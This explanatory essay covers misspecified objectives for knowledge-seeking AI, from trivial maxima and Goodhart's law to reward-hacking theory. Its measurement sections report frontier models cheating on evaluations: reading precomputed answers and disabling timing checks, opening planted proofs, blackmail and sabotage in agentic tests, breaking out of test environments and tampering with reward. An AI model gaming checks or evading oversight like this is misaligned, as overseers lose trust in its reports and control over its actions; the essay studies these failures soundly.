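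### An ideal learner and the encrypted stream

A compressing agent can earn almost a billion bits of reward from the encrypted stream. The definitions above let us work out what an ideal information-seeking agent would earn from the same stream. The following analysis is not a published result.

Suppose the agent knows the cipher and knows that the message is all zeros, but doesn't know the fixed 256-bit key. If it considers all 2²⁵⁶ keys equally likely, it starts with 256 bits of uncertainty. Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so the agent expects to gain at most 256 bits of information, whether the stream contains a thousand bits or a billion.

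The ideal agent would also get the information gain early, because it can try every key and needs only slightly more than the first 256 bits of the stream to identify the right one. After that, it learns nothing new from the rest of the stream or from somebody revealing the key.

If a device drew new keys at random, they would restore the agent's interest only briefly. Once the agent was confident that the device worked by chance, each new key would be noise, like the next picture on the television. But if the keys came from a long list that already existed, the agent could keep earning up to 256 bits for each one.

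Some of this advantage comes from the unlimited computing power, which largely protects a compressing agent too. A real agent has to use an approximation. If it measures only how its beliefs about the key change, it still gets no more than 256 bits. If it measures information gain by how much its prediction errors fall, learning the key may again earn it credit for every part of the stream that the key makes predictable, provided the agent can run the cipher. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe information gain and compression progress as closely related, though neither fully covers the other, and in practice an agent that started with one as its objective could easily end up with something like the other.

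In its ideal form, information gain therefore handles the encrypted stream well, but it handles fixed, arbitrary data much less well. Suppose somebody long ago carved the results of a million coin tosses on a wall. The carving never changes, so reading it teaches the agent something permanent about its world, much as exploring a maze does. If each possible carving counts as a separate hypothesis, reading the whole wall yields a million bits, while picking the right law of gravity from a thousand candidates yields only about 10.

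The agent would probably still identify the law long before it finished reading the wall, because nearly everything that moves provides evidence about gravity. Knowing physics would also help it build better instruments and so learn more. Orseau and colleagues' proof partly supports the claim that the agent would learn the law, because an agent that can predict the consequences of every action must have learned whatever laws determine them. But the proof covers only the long run, not how the agent spends its time before then. Once the agent knew the laws, most of what remained to be learned would be arbitrary detail, and it would use its better instruments to collect that detail by reading more walls.

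The designer could write the hypotheses differently, so that the carving counts as the outcome of chance. The wall would then be worth nothing to the agent, because there is nothing more to learn about a known chance process. But many valuable facts also depend a lot on chance. The human genome has about three billion letters, and much of the sequence could have turned out otherwise. Counting accidental sequences as noise would make most of the genome worth nothing to the agent, while counting them as knowledge would make three billion letters picked at random worth at least as much as the genome.

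## Why a stated objective and the intended one come apart

People who propose a knowledge objective often overlook the easiest way to score high on it. The same happens with objectives unrelated to knowledge. Researchers have explained this with informal arguments and theorems, and since 2025 they have measured it in leading language models.

### The option nobody considered

Arbital states the problem of the unforeseen maximum with two standards and two sets of options. U is the objective the designer writes down, and V is the standard by which the designer would judge the result. N is the set of options the designer thinks of, and M is the set the machine can search, which contains N and much else. Then let

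π₁ = the option in N with the highest expected U

π₀ = the option in M with the highest expected U

The designer sees that π₁ does well by both U and V, and concludes that it would be good to build a machine that maximises U. But the machine chooses π₀, and the plan fails if V(π₀) is far below V(π₁). For Schmidhuber's objective, π₁ is doing art and science, and π₀ is the device that encrypts zeros and then reveals the key.

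If the designer ranked every option in N correctly, comparing U with V on familiar cases won't expose the problem. Testing an early version of the machine won't expose it either if that version can't yet carry out π₀.

Part of the explanation is the number of possible options. A designer who examines a thousand options drawn at random from a billion has a one-in-a-million chance of seeing the best one. Arbital adds that people look for normal ways to achieve a goal, ones they would like, so an option that is both strange and worthless never comes to mind. They may also resist criticism of the objective because they are attached to the noble goal behind it.

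The evidence for the psychological claim is a few cases in which a critic found a flaw the proposer had missed, so the claim is more a plausible guess than a finding. Still, it affects what designers should do. If size were the only problem, they could list more options. But if they search only among options they like, a longer list will have the same gap, and they would do better to show the proposal to someone who wants it to fail.

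### Extreme solutions and patches

A designer may foresee roughly what the machine will do but not how extreme a version it will choose. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* describes how Hibbard suggested early on that an AI should aim to make people smile, and Yudkowsky answered that such an AI would fill space with microscopic smiling faces. Halving the material in each face doubles the number of faces that a given amount of material can make, so the AI would get the highest count by making the faces as small as possible. More generally, the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that maximising a formula that includes only some features of a solution tends to push the other features to extreme values.

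In another of Arbital's examples, a designer asks a machine to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water. The machine floods the workplace because its objective rises with every bucket. The designer forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, so it builds helpers to carry the water. The designer then sets the objective to 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and to 0 otherwise. The machine's estimated chance of success is already 99.9%, but it can reach 99.99% by having helpers refill the cauldron repeatedly, so the flood continues.

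Each patch removes the remaining option that scores highest on U, and the next highest is often just as strange. Arbital calls this the nearest unblocked strategy, and it is why a rule against encryption would not fix Schmidhuber's objective. Arbital presents the pattern as a hypothesis, and it surely has exceptions. A machine with few options has few loopholes, and a patient designer could close them all, but a machine meant to make discoveries needs many options.

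### Four ways a proxy fails

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control, an observation now called Goodhart's law. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises these mechanisms.

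Regressional Goodhart occurs because a proxy measures the goal with some error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height is correlated with ability, but imperfectly, so the tallest candidate is usually not the best.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a proxy beyond the range in which it tracks the goal. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. The encrypted stream is another example, because large gains in compression no longer indicate real discoveries once a device is built to produce them.

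Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal share a cause but the proxy doesn't produce the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers may be longer and better, but training a model to write longer answers doesn't make them informative.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that deliberately games the proxy. The same 2022 paper did not test this because its models were not capable enough to do it, and warned that its results might not hold for models that were.

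How much harm a proxy does depends heavily on the size of its rare errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the simple model

measure = goal + discrepancy

Suppose a machine scores a million research proposals whose true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the discrepancies between the scores and the true values follow the same bell curve, the top-scoring proposal will have a score of about 6.9 and a true value of about 3.4. The score is twice the true value, but the choice is still excellent, since only about one proposal in 3,000 is that good.

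Now suppose that the score is exactly right for all but 100 randomly chosen proposals, whose errors are enormous and vary widely in size. The proposal with the largest error gets the top score. Its true value is 0 on average, so the machine does no better than if it had picked a proposal at random.

The 2024 paper also shows a worse case, in which the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Huge errors are then more common than huge successes, and among the highest scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to discrepancies that depend on the goal. For a knowledge objective, it therefore matters whether the machine can produce its own outliers, as the encrypting device does a billion bits at a time.

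### When nobody can hack a proxy

A designer might hope to find a proxy that is merely simpler than the true goal and never conflicts with it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that this is almost never possible. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and J is the total reward that a policy can expect. They call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

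J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, somewhere a change that improves the score on one reward lowers it on the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point for the attic and none for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, and none for the kitchen, is not hackable. Raising its score means cleaning at least one more of those two rooms, so even if the robot stops cleaning the kitchen, the owner's total does not fall.

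The second proxy is safe only if the robot must either clean a room or not, and cannot leave the choice to chance. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, scores only 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem covers every environment with finitely many states and actions. If the robot may randomise freely, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rank them all equal, which makes it useless. The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. This makes each reward like an even slope on a map of possible policies. If two slopes point in different directions, some small change in policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

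Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help, because they can still be changed slightly in every direction. If the list of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, but the designer still has to find it. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for every room is unhackable if the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if the kitchen's value is 3 instead of 2.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only conflict involves behaviour that training would never produce. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, although doing so would earn low proxy reward and high true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and argues that it should specify how low the true reward must fall before it counts as hacking.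 Still, the theorem means that a designer cannot argue that a proxy is safe merely because it leaves out only a few things. Researchers have to observe machines in practice to learn how often they exploit the difference between the proxy and the true reward.

### Two measurements

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gave OpenAI's model o3 two collections of programming and research tasks and looked for runs in which the model sought a high score without doing the task. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already computed, and returned that answer. It also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so it appeared to finish almost instantly.

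METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of harder AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because the model can read the scoring program. Both figures may be too low, because METR read in full only the runs that looked suspicious and the runs on tasks where it had already found cheating.

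More than a year later, *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current agents on ten kinds of task. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work, but also contains a planted clue to a shortcut. For example, an agent might have to work out where a photograph was taken by looking at it, while a file elsewhere on the computer gives the coordinates. The agent is allowed to notice the file, but trying to read it counts as cheating.

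Average cheating rates across the ten categories ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. In the category closest to a knowledge objective, agents were asked to prove an open mathematical conjecture by themselves but had access to a link to a supposed proof. All nine agents opened the planted proof in more than half of their runs, including Claude Opus 5.5, which did so in 62%. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that leading models also tend to obtain the answers to hard programming problems instead of deriving them.

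These percentages don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers deliberately gave the models opportunities to cheat. They also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases with its maker's own software and in 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. It is also unclear whether cheating is becoming more common. Phan and colleagues found that two older models cheated less than newer ones on the same tasks, while *EvilGenie* (2025) found a decline over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, though the models may now cheat on harder tasks instead. Neither METR nor Phan and colleagues rewarded the models for high scores. According to METR, the models learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, and kept doing it afterward.

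### Whether a clever machine would know what we meant

One objection is that a machine clever enough to build an encrypting device would realise that nobody wanted a billion zeros. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised a similar objection in a public debate on AI risk. She called it a fallacy to imagine a machine that surpasses people in every respect but lacks the common sense to see why they made a request.

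Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer a similar objection in *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a machine whose only goal is to make tiny titanium cubes. It understands people and makes no error about the world, but nothing it knows about human wishes leads to more cubes. They compare it to a skilled driver who has no interest in going where you want to go.

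There is some evidence that today's models can recognize what a user intends and still cheat. After o3 had planned the trick with the graphics chip, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On a related task, telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. *BAITBENCH* (2026) found that a prompt asking for valid work reduced cheating by only about 6 percentage points, from a rate above 50%. Phan and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 5, asked to design a protein, wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs, then opened the file in its next step.

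Other results are harder to interpret. On some tasks, o3 reliably said that its tricks were what the user wanted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that models it tested on cybersecurity tasks called their own cheating wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules, or treated the test as a game in which tricks are welcome. The evidence shows that a model can know what somebody meant and do something else, but not how often models cheat because they misunderstood.

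Mitchell's objection is still useful. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* accepts that knowledge doesn't supply goals, but argues that designers can build goals out of what a machine already knows. Early writers expected a machine to improve so suddenly that designers would have to give it a goal, written as a formula, before it learned anything. Language models learn gradually, so developers can stop partway, when a model already has a usable concept of, say, human flourishing, and train it to pursue that. A fairly small number of human judgments then has a large effect. Designers can select a concept the model has already learned instead of defining the goal themselves, although they can still select the wrong one.

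### How wrong an objective can be

Arguments about unforeseen maxima can suggest that an objective has to be exactly right. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the case for this idea from extremal Goodhart. Two sets of values may agree over a limited range of options but disagree over the far larger range that a very powerful machine searches. The option that is best by the slightly wrong values may then be no better by the right ones than an option picked at random.

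Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight, because it needs an account of when and why the agreement breaks down. He also points out that it would apply to differences between people. Yudkowsky has argued that a future would lose its worth if it repeated one perfect experience forever, or if people lived in illusions cut off from reality. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with either. If small differences in values are ruinous, then most people's ideal futures are ruinous by most other people's standards. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better than that.

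He also repeats Katja Grace's remark that Yudkowsky's examples are rather particular ways of being slightly wrong, since each removes something altogether. Omitting something can lose far more value than weighting it slightly wrong. Suppose a machine divides its effort between physics and biology, and the true value of its work is √p + √b, where p and b are the shares of effort. If its objective overvalues biology by 10%, it spends about 55% of its effort on biology and loses only about 0.1% of the achievable value. If its objective omits physics, it spends nothing on physics and loses 29%. If each field is worthless without the other, so that the true value is √(p × b), omitting physics loses all of the value.

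An objective with slightly wrong weights can therefore be nearly harmless, even if a machine maximises it perfectly. This limits the pessimistic argument, but it hardly applies to rewarding a machine for bits or true sentences, because those measures omit nearly everything that makes some knowledge more worth having than other knowledge.

### Remedies that keep the objective

Several remedies leave the rewarded concept alone and change how the machine pursues it. One is to replace an open-ended goal with a limited task, such as measuring the distance to one galaxy to within 1%, so that the machine has less reason to seek ever more of something. But as the cauldron example shows, a maximiser can still go to extremes to make a modest success more certain. Skalse and colleagues' theorem also implies that a reward for a narrow task will almost always conflict somewhere with our broader values.

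Mild optimisation tries to stop the machine from fully maximising its score. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the top few per cent of options instead of taking the best. In the example with a million proposals and 100 enormous errors, picking at random from the top 1% gives an average true value of about 2.6, while choosing the top-scoring proposal gives 0. The method depends on bad options being rare. If 2% of the proposals had enormous errors, they would fill the entire top 1%, and the average would fall to 0.

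Telling the machine to accept any option that is good enough is less reliable. Flooding the room also fills the cauldron, and part of the machine's planning process may select the flood for an unrelated reason, such as saving disk space. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems, on the grounds that nobody can tell in advance where further optimisation starts to do harm. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't establish where developers should stop.

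Conservative concepts keep the machine close to examples that people have approved. This should exclude the encrypting device, which doesn't resemble any approved way of doing science. It would also exclude a lot of science, because important discoveries often come from methods and observations that nobody had approved beforehand.

The remaining approach is to have the machine learn its objective from human judgments or examples instead of following a written formula. Arbital warns that a complicated learned objective can have an unforeseen maximum just as a simple written one can. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how easily a model can game even a reward meant to encourage honesty. One model learned during training to earn such a reward by adding excessive disclaimers, which was part of the reason Anthropic discarded three days of training.

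The content of the examples also matters a lot. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 to behave well in fictional dilemmas. In the tests, the model worked as an agent and could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The amount of training text is given in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

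| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, in which it also discusses its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows use the same kind of case and show the same good conduct, so most of the difference probably comes from the reasons. The result for the advice is more surprising, because the model faces no dilemma in that text and takes no action, yet the advice worked as well as 28 times as much text that resembled the tests. This depended on the quality of the advice. Claude rewrote each piece to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and without that step the rate was 19%.

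The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated audit. Training on cases like the tests improved test scores but did not make the model behave better in separate audits. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although this material hardly resembled the test.

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. To test the effect of such rewards, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks that the company knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other computer systems and tampered with its own reward. The company's released models did nothing as serious in the same cybersecurity simulations, but their training had also included faulty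 tasks. When Anthropic reviewed its training tasks in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems, including rewards a model could get by cheating.

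## What it would mean to reward understanding instead

Limited tasks, mild optimisation and better training examples all leave knowledge as the thing to be maximised. *Decoding, not encoding*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, instead proposes rewarding a machine for understanding how knowledge is encoded, especially by people. Its author accepts Yudkowsky's point that a machine rewarded for encoding knowledge can easily score high by doing something worthless.

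The author expected that a machine rewarded for understanding could encode knowledge as people do, because it would know how they encode it. With sensors like our eyes and ears, it would have at least as good a model of reality as we do, and it would think much faster. The author compared it to people who had lived for thousands of subjective years, and thought it could do whatever we would find useful if we had longer to think.

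### A copied brain

A reader asked whether a machine would satisfy this goal by simulating a human brain almost perfectly, along with the knowledge in it. The author thought not, though it depended on how the simulation worked. A machine might learn from brain scans where every cell is and how the cells interact. It could then run the whole circuit while knowing very little about the information inside or what it means.

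This answer deals with a trivial solution to any objective based on storage, since an exact copy of a brain stores everything the brain does. But the answer is hard to turn into a score. The simulated person could explain the tides as well as the original, so an examiner who only asked questions would find nothing missing. To give the machine a low score, the examiner would have to separate what the simulated person grasps from what the machine running the simulation grasps. The author did not explain how to do that.

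The reader also asked whether this goal was the machine's entire utility function, and what the machine would do once it had a precise model of human encoding. The author conceded that understanding the encoding, as a final goal, is not a valid utility function for alignment or for anything really useful. The author still claimed that the new goal lacks the simple maximum Yudkowsky had found in the old one, and that it might be enough to produce a very capable machine. The author did not know whether the designer should also build in statements about what the machine ought to do.

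The concession seems right, and even the remaining claim is doubtful. If only encodings in human brains count, the machine can finish its task, and the goal then gives it no reason to do anything for us. If every encoding counts, the encrypted stream is again a trivial solution, almost unchanged, because the machine gets credit for another encoding each time it uses a new key. To rule this out, understanding has to mean more than being able to decode.

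### Two informal tests

*Understanding is translation*, another forum post, suggests asking whether somebody can translate between X and some Y, in both directions, instead of asking whether they understand X. If a teacher picks a Y that the students already understand and drills them in both directions, the students will begin to "understand" X. This test separates understanding a brain from copying it. A machine that understood the brain could translate from the activity of the brain's cells to a sentence and back, which running a copy of the circuit does not require. But anyone with the key to a cipher can also translate in both directions without mistakes, even if they don't understand the messages.

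*Truly Part Of You* offers a more demanding test: how would you regenerate a thought if somebody deleted it? A physicist who forgot the formula for the swing of a pendulum could derive it again from Newton's laws. An agent that lost a random 256-bit key could not rebuild it from anything else it understood, and searching for it would take far too long, so the test rightly gives no credit for the key.

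The test also gives no credit for much that is worth knowing, such as the sequence of a gene or the date of a battle, which nobody could regenerate from general principles. A machine rewarded for passing the test could also just keep backups. The post recommends answering the question and then imagining that the answer's source is deleted too, but a machine can back up its backups. The post gives people advice about how to think, so this is not a criticism of it.

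### Grasping how things depend on one another

Philosophers have more developed accounts of understanding. In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), Kvanvig argues that a person can know many separate facts about a subject, but understands it only by grasping how those facts fit together, including which explain which. His example is the Comanche, who dominated the southern plains of North America from the late seventeenth century to the late nineteenth. Someone who understands this history can recite dates and battles and also sees why the Comanche became dominant.

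On Grimm's account, understanding how something works means grasping how its parts depend on one another, and so being able to tell how a change in one would affect the rest. The scientist who identified the type of spring in the earlier example can do this, because the notebook entry and the law together give the stretch under any weight. Recording hundreds of times as many bits did not give the camera any understanding.

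Both accounts exclude a disk full of noise and a memorised telephone directory, because their entries do not depend on one another. It is less clear that they exclude a long list of sums, because sums follow from general rules. But a machine that grasps the rules of addition gains no further understanding by doing the billionth sum.

An objective built on dependence would still have a trivial solution. Suppose a box has ten switches and one lamp, and a device wires it by tossing a coin for each of the 2¹⁰ (1,024) switch settings to decide whether that setting lights the lamp. An agent that tries every setting knows how the lamp depends on the switches. It can say what would happen if somebody flipped the third switch, so it fully meets Grimm's condition. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to wire such a box, and the agent can keep building and mastering new ones for as long as it has materials. Grimm is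 explaining what understanding is, not which things deserve it, so the boxes are a problem for the objective's designer rather than for him.

### Useful falsehoods and intelligible theories

Catherine Elgin starts from the fact that scientists understand a lot with the help of theories they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. No real gas is like that, but the law helps us understand how real gases behave. Another of her examples is a young pupil who believes that humans descended from apes. On her account, humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape, so the belief is strictly false. The pupil still understands more than a classmate who thinks humans have no animal ancestors.

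In *True Enough* (2017) and earlier papers, Elgin therefore describes understanding as a grasp of a whole, systematically connected body of information. It has to be grounded in fact, respond to evidence and support nontrivial inferences, but some of its statements can be false. This conflicts with an objective that counts true beliefs and subtracts a penalty for false ones, because a machine would lose points for using the ideal gas law. Elgin's view also conflicts with Kvanvig's, which allows false beliefs only at the edges of what someone understands.

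Elgin is convincing about how science works, but her view makes the score harder to write, because some falsehoods earn credit and others don't, depending on what someone wants to do with them. For example, the ideal gas law is close enough for air at room temperature but useless for predicting when a gas will turn to liquid.

Henk de Regt argues in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise roughly what it implies without doing an exact calculation. His standard example is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules. With this theory, you can tell that heating a gas in a sealed container must raise the pressure, without calculating by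 how much, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often.

De Regt and Dennis Dieks earlier imagined an oracle whose predictions always come true. Scientists would not be satisfied with it, because they would have no insight into how it arrived at its predictions.

This condition seems to exclude the encrypted stream. Cryptographers design ciphers so that changing one bit of the key unpredictably changes about half of the output, so a person who has the key and the program still can't anticipate the output without calculating it. But intelligibility depends on the skills of whoever uses the theory. For a computer that runs ciphers almost instantly, it isn't clear how recognising a consequence would differ from calculating it.

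The designer could require theories that people can understand. That would exclude the stream, but it might also exclude discoveries that people cannot follow. A proof of 17 million lines, such as the one Alpöge and Claude produced, can settle a question without giving anyone a sense of why the answer is true.

### If understanding is compression

Daniel Wilkenfeld's account is the closest to a formula. In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), he argues that understanding something means having a compact representation of it, which he calls a kernel, and being able to generate the information one needs from it. For example, Newton's law and a few starting positions are a kernel from which one can work out how any number of apples fall.

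The switch boxes do badly by this standard, because each one takes about 1,024 bits to describe, however well the agent knows it. A disk of noise has no kernel shorter than itself. The account also distinguishes understanding from ordinary compression. A program like gzip can shrink a physics textbook to less than half its size, but it cannot use the shrunken file to answer a question about physics.

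One reader responded to the decoding proposal by recommending a draft book by Dan Burfoot that explains why compression is a good measure of understanding. But measuring understanding by compression restores the goal that the proposal was meant to replace. If a machine's score for understanding is the number of bits it can generate minus the length of its kernel, then it gets the same score for the billion encrypted zeros as it would under Schmidhuber's reward.

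Wilkenfeld's account can exclude the encrypted zeros because it requires the kernel to generate information that is useful in the context, and nobody has a use for them. Schmidhuber's objective has no such requirement. But usefulness is the only part of Wilkenfeld's account that excludes the stream, which would be a great success if judged by compression alone. A designer who adopted the account would have to specify what is useful and to whom, as with Looks's proposal to weight data by importance.

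A designer might instead combine the accounts and reward a machine for grasping dependencies that have short descriptions. This would exclude the random boxes and the noise, but not the stream, since every bit of it depends on the key through a short program. Rewarding the machine only for rules it has not met before would limit what it could gain from the stream. A new key for a familiar cipher changes a value but not the rule, so the machine would earn a reward only in the first round.

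Compression progress has no such limit, so the objection doesn't completely rule out rewarding understanding. How much this helps depends on whether the machine can also make new rules. A cipher that scrambles its input according to a table of 1,000 random bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. The designer would have to say when two of them count as the same rule, and it is hard to see how without already knowing which differences matter.

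### Definitions that models can state but not use

Even with a good definition of understanding, we have to test whether a machine meets it. With people, we usually ask a few questions and assume that someone who answers them correctly understands the rest of the subject. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues examined this assumption in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025).

Their argument begins with why short exams work. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so an examiner can choose a few questions that catch all of them. Let f* be the correct interpretation of the concept and F the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions S is a keystone set if

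any f in F that agrees with f* on S agrees with f* everywhere

and no smaller part of S would do. The guarantee covers only interpretations in F. A language model may have one that no person would have, and so answer every question in S correctly while going wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a potemkin, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great. The examiner makes the same mistake as the designer who searches only the options that come to mind, when the machine can choose from many more.

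The study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first had to define a concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The model then had to use the concept by classifying examples, generating new ones under given constraints, and editing a text so that it did or did not fit the concept.

The failure rates below cover only cases in which the model had defined the concept correctly. They range from 0 (no failures) to 1 (performance no better than chance).

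| Task | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 |
| Generating examples | 0.40 |
| Editing examples | 0.40 |

For the yes-or-no classifications, a rate of 0.55 means the models got slightly more than a quarter wrong. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to fill a gap in a poem that followed the scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and then identified the result as wrong.

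This last step suggests that the model did not simply have a mistaken idea of rhyme, since a consistent mistake would have led it to approve its own word. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore measured inconsistency separately, by asking models to produce examples of a concept and then judge whether their own answers were examples of it. The average inconsistency was 0.22, on a scale where 1 again means chance. In a further automated test, models wrote questions, answered them and marked the answers, and the failure rate was at least 0.62.

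The study's weak point is its assumption that people who can state a definition can also apply it, when many students cannot. In 1990 the physicist Eric Mazur gave his Harvard students a test of simple questions about forces. They could all recite Newton's third law, which implies that a truck and a car push on each other equally hard when they collide, but many still answered that the truck pushes harder. If people can have potemkins too, a definition was never a keystone for them either. The experiment would then show that definitions are a poor test of understanding, which is less surprising than models misunderstanding in ways people never would.

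The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their rates can't be assumed to hold for current models. But the argument about F does not depend on the rates. If a designer rewarded a machine only for giving good definitions, it would have no incentive to acquire whatever else people who can give them usually have. Rewarding applications as well is clearly better, but the machine would still have no incentive to acquire anything beyond the definitions and the applications the designer chose.

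### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Prediction is a harder test to pass by reciting something. Keyon Vafa, who worked on the potemkin study, and colleagues examined it in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Their example comes from the history of astronomy. Kepler could predict where planets would go by describing their paths as ellipses. Newton explained the ellipses with a law of force that also covers tides, pendulums and cannonballs:

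F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The force between two bodies depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and on the distance r between them, while G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. It had about 109 million adjustable numbers and learned only to predict the planets' next positions. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

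The researchers then trained the network a little further on a related task, predicting the force on a planet. If it had organised what it learned around masses, distances and forces, it should have learned this easily from a few examples. Instead, the forces it predicted were badly wrong. The researchers also used a program that searches for a simple formula to fit a set of numbers. The formula it found for the network's predictions looked nothing like Newton's law, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The same program recovered the law when the researchers gave it predictions made from the true state of each system.

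The task was harder than it may look because positions alone reveal little about a planet's mass, which the force depends on. A light planet and a heavy one at the same distance from a star follow almost the same orbit. But positions do show how a planet's acceleration changes with distance, and the fitted formulas did not have the inverse-square pattern either.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three leading language models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, some of the forces in a solar system and asked them to predict the rest. The laws implied by the models' answers were wrong too. The models could state Newton's law, which surely appeared many times in their training data, but they did not use it on a problem where it applied.

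Another experiment, on the board game Othello, helps explain the result. A network trained to predict legal moves often reconstructed the wrong board, but one with the same legal next moves. It had kept the distinctions it needed to predict the next move and blurred others, and a reward for prediction gives a network no reason to do otherwise.

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues revisited the orbits and got a better result from a general-purpose transformer. They had it predict positions as continuous quantities instead of choosing from a list of values, and added noise during training so that it learned to recover from small errors. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole curve to the past, and developed internal quantities that corresponded to Newton's forces.

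So the failure Vafa and colleagues found is not a limit on what such networks can learn. More important for a designer, the Kepler-like and Newton-like networks were both trained to predict the next position. They differed in how much of the past they could use, and the researchers chose that restriction knowing which theory they hoped to find. Someone looking for an undiscovered law would not have that knowledge.

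Testing the two networks on new kinds of problems would distinguish them, because an ellipse doesn't help predict a tide. This is probably the best practical test of understanding anyone has. It still requires an examiner who can choose suitable new problems and either knows the right answers or can wait to see what happens.

### Getting a machine to report what it knows

Sometimes the examiner cannot find out the answer, but the machine may know it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this problem. In its example, a machine operates a vault that protects a diamond with a complicated system of cameras, locks and traps. Part of the machine, the predictor, works out what the cameras will show after any series of actions, and people approve a plan if the predicted video looks good.

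A thief might tape a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and then take the diamond, so the video would show nothing wrong. The predictor may well represent the theft internally, because it has to account for the picture to predict the video. The problem is getting the predictor to report the theft.

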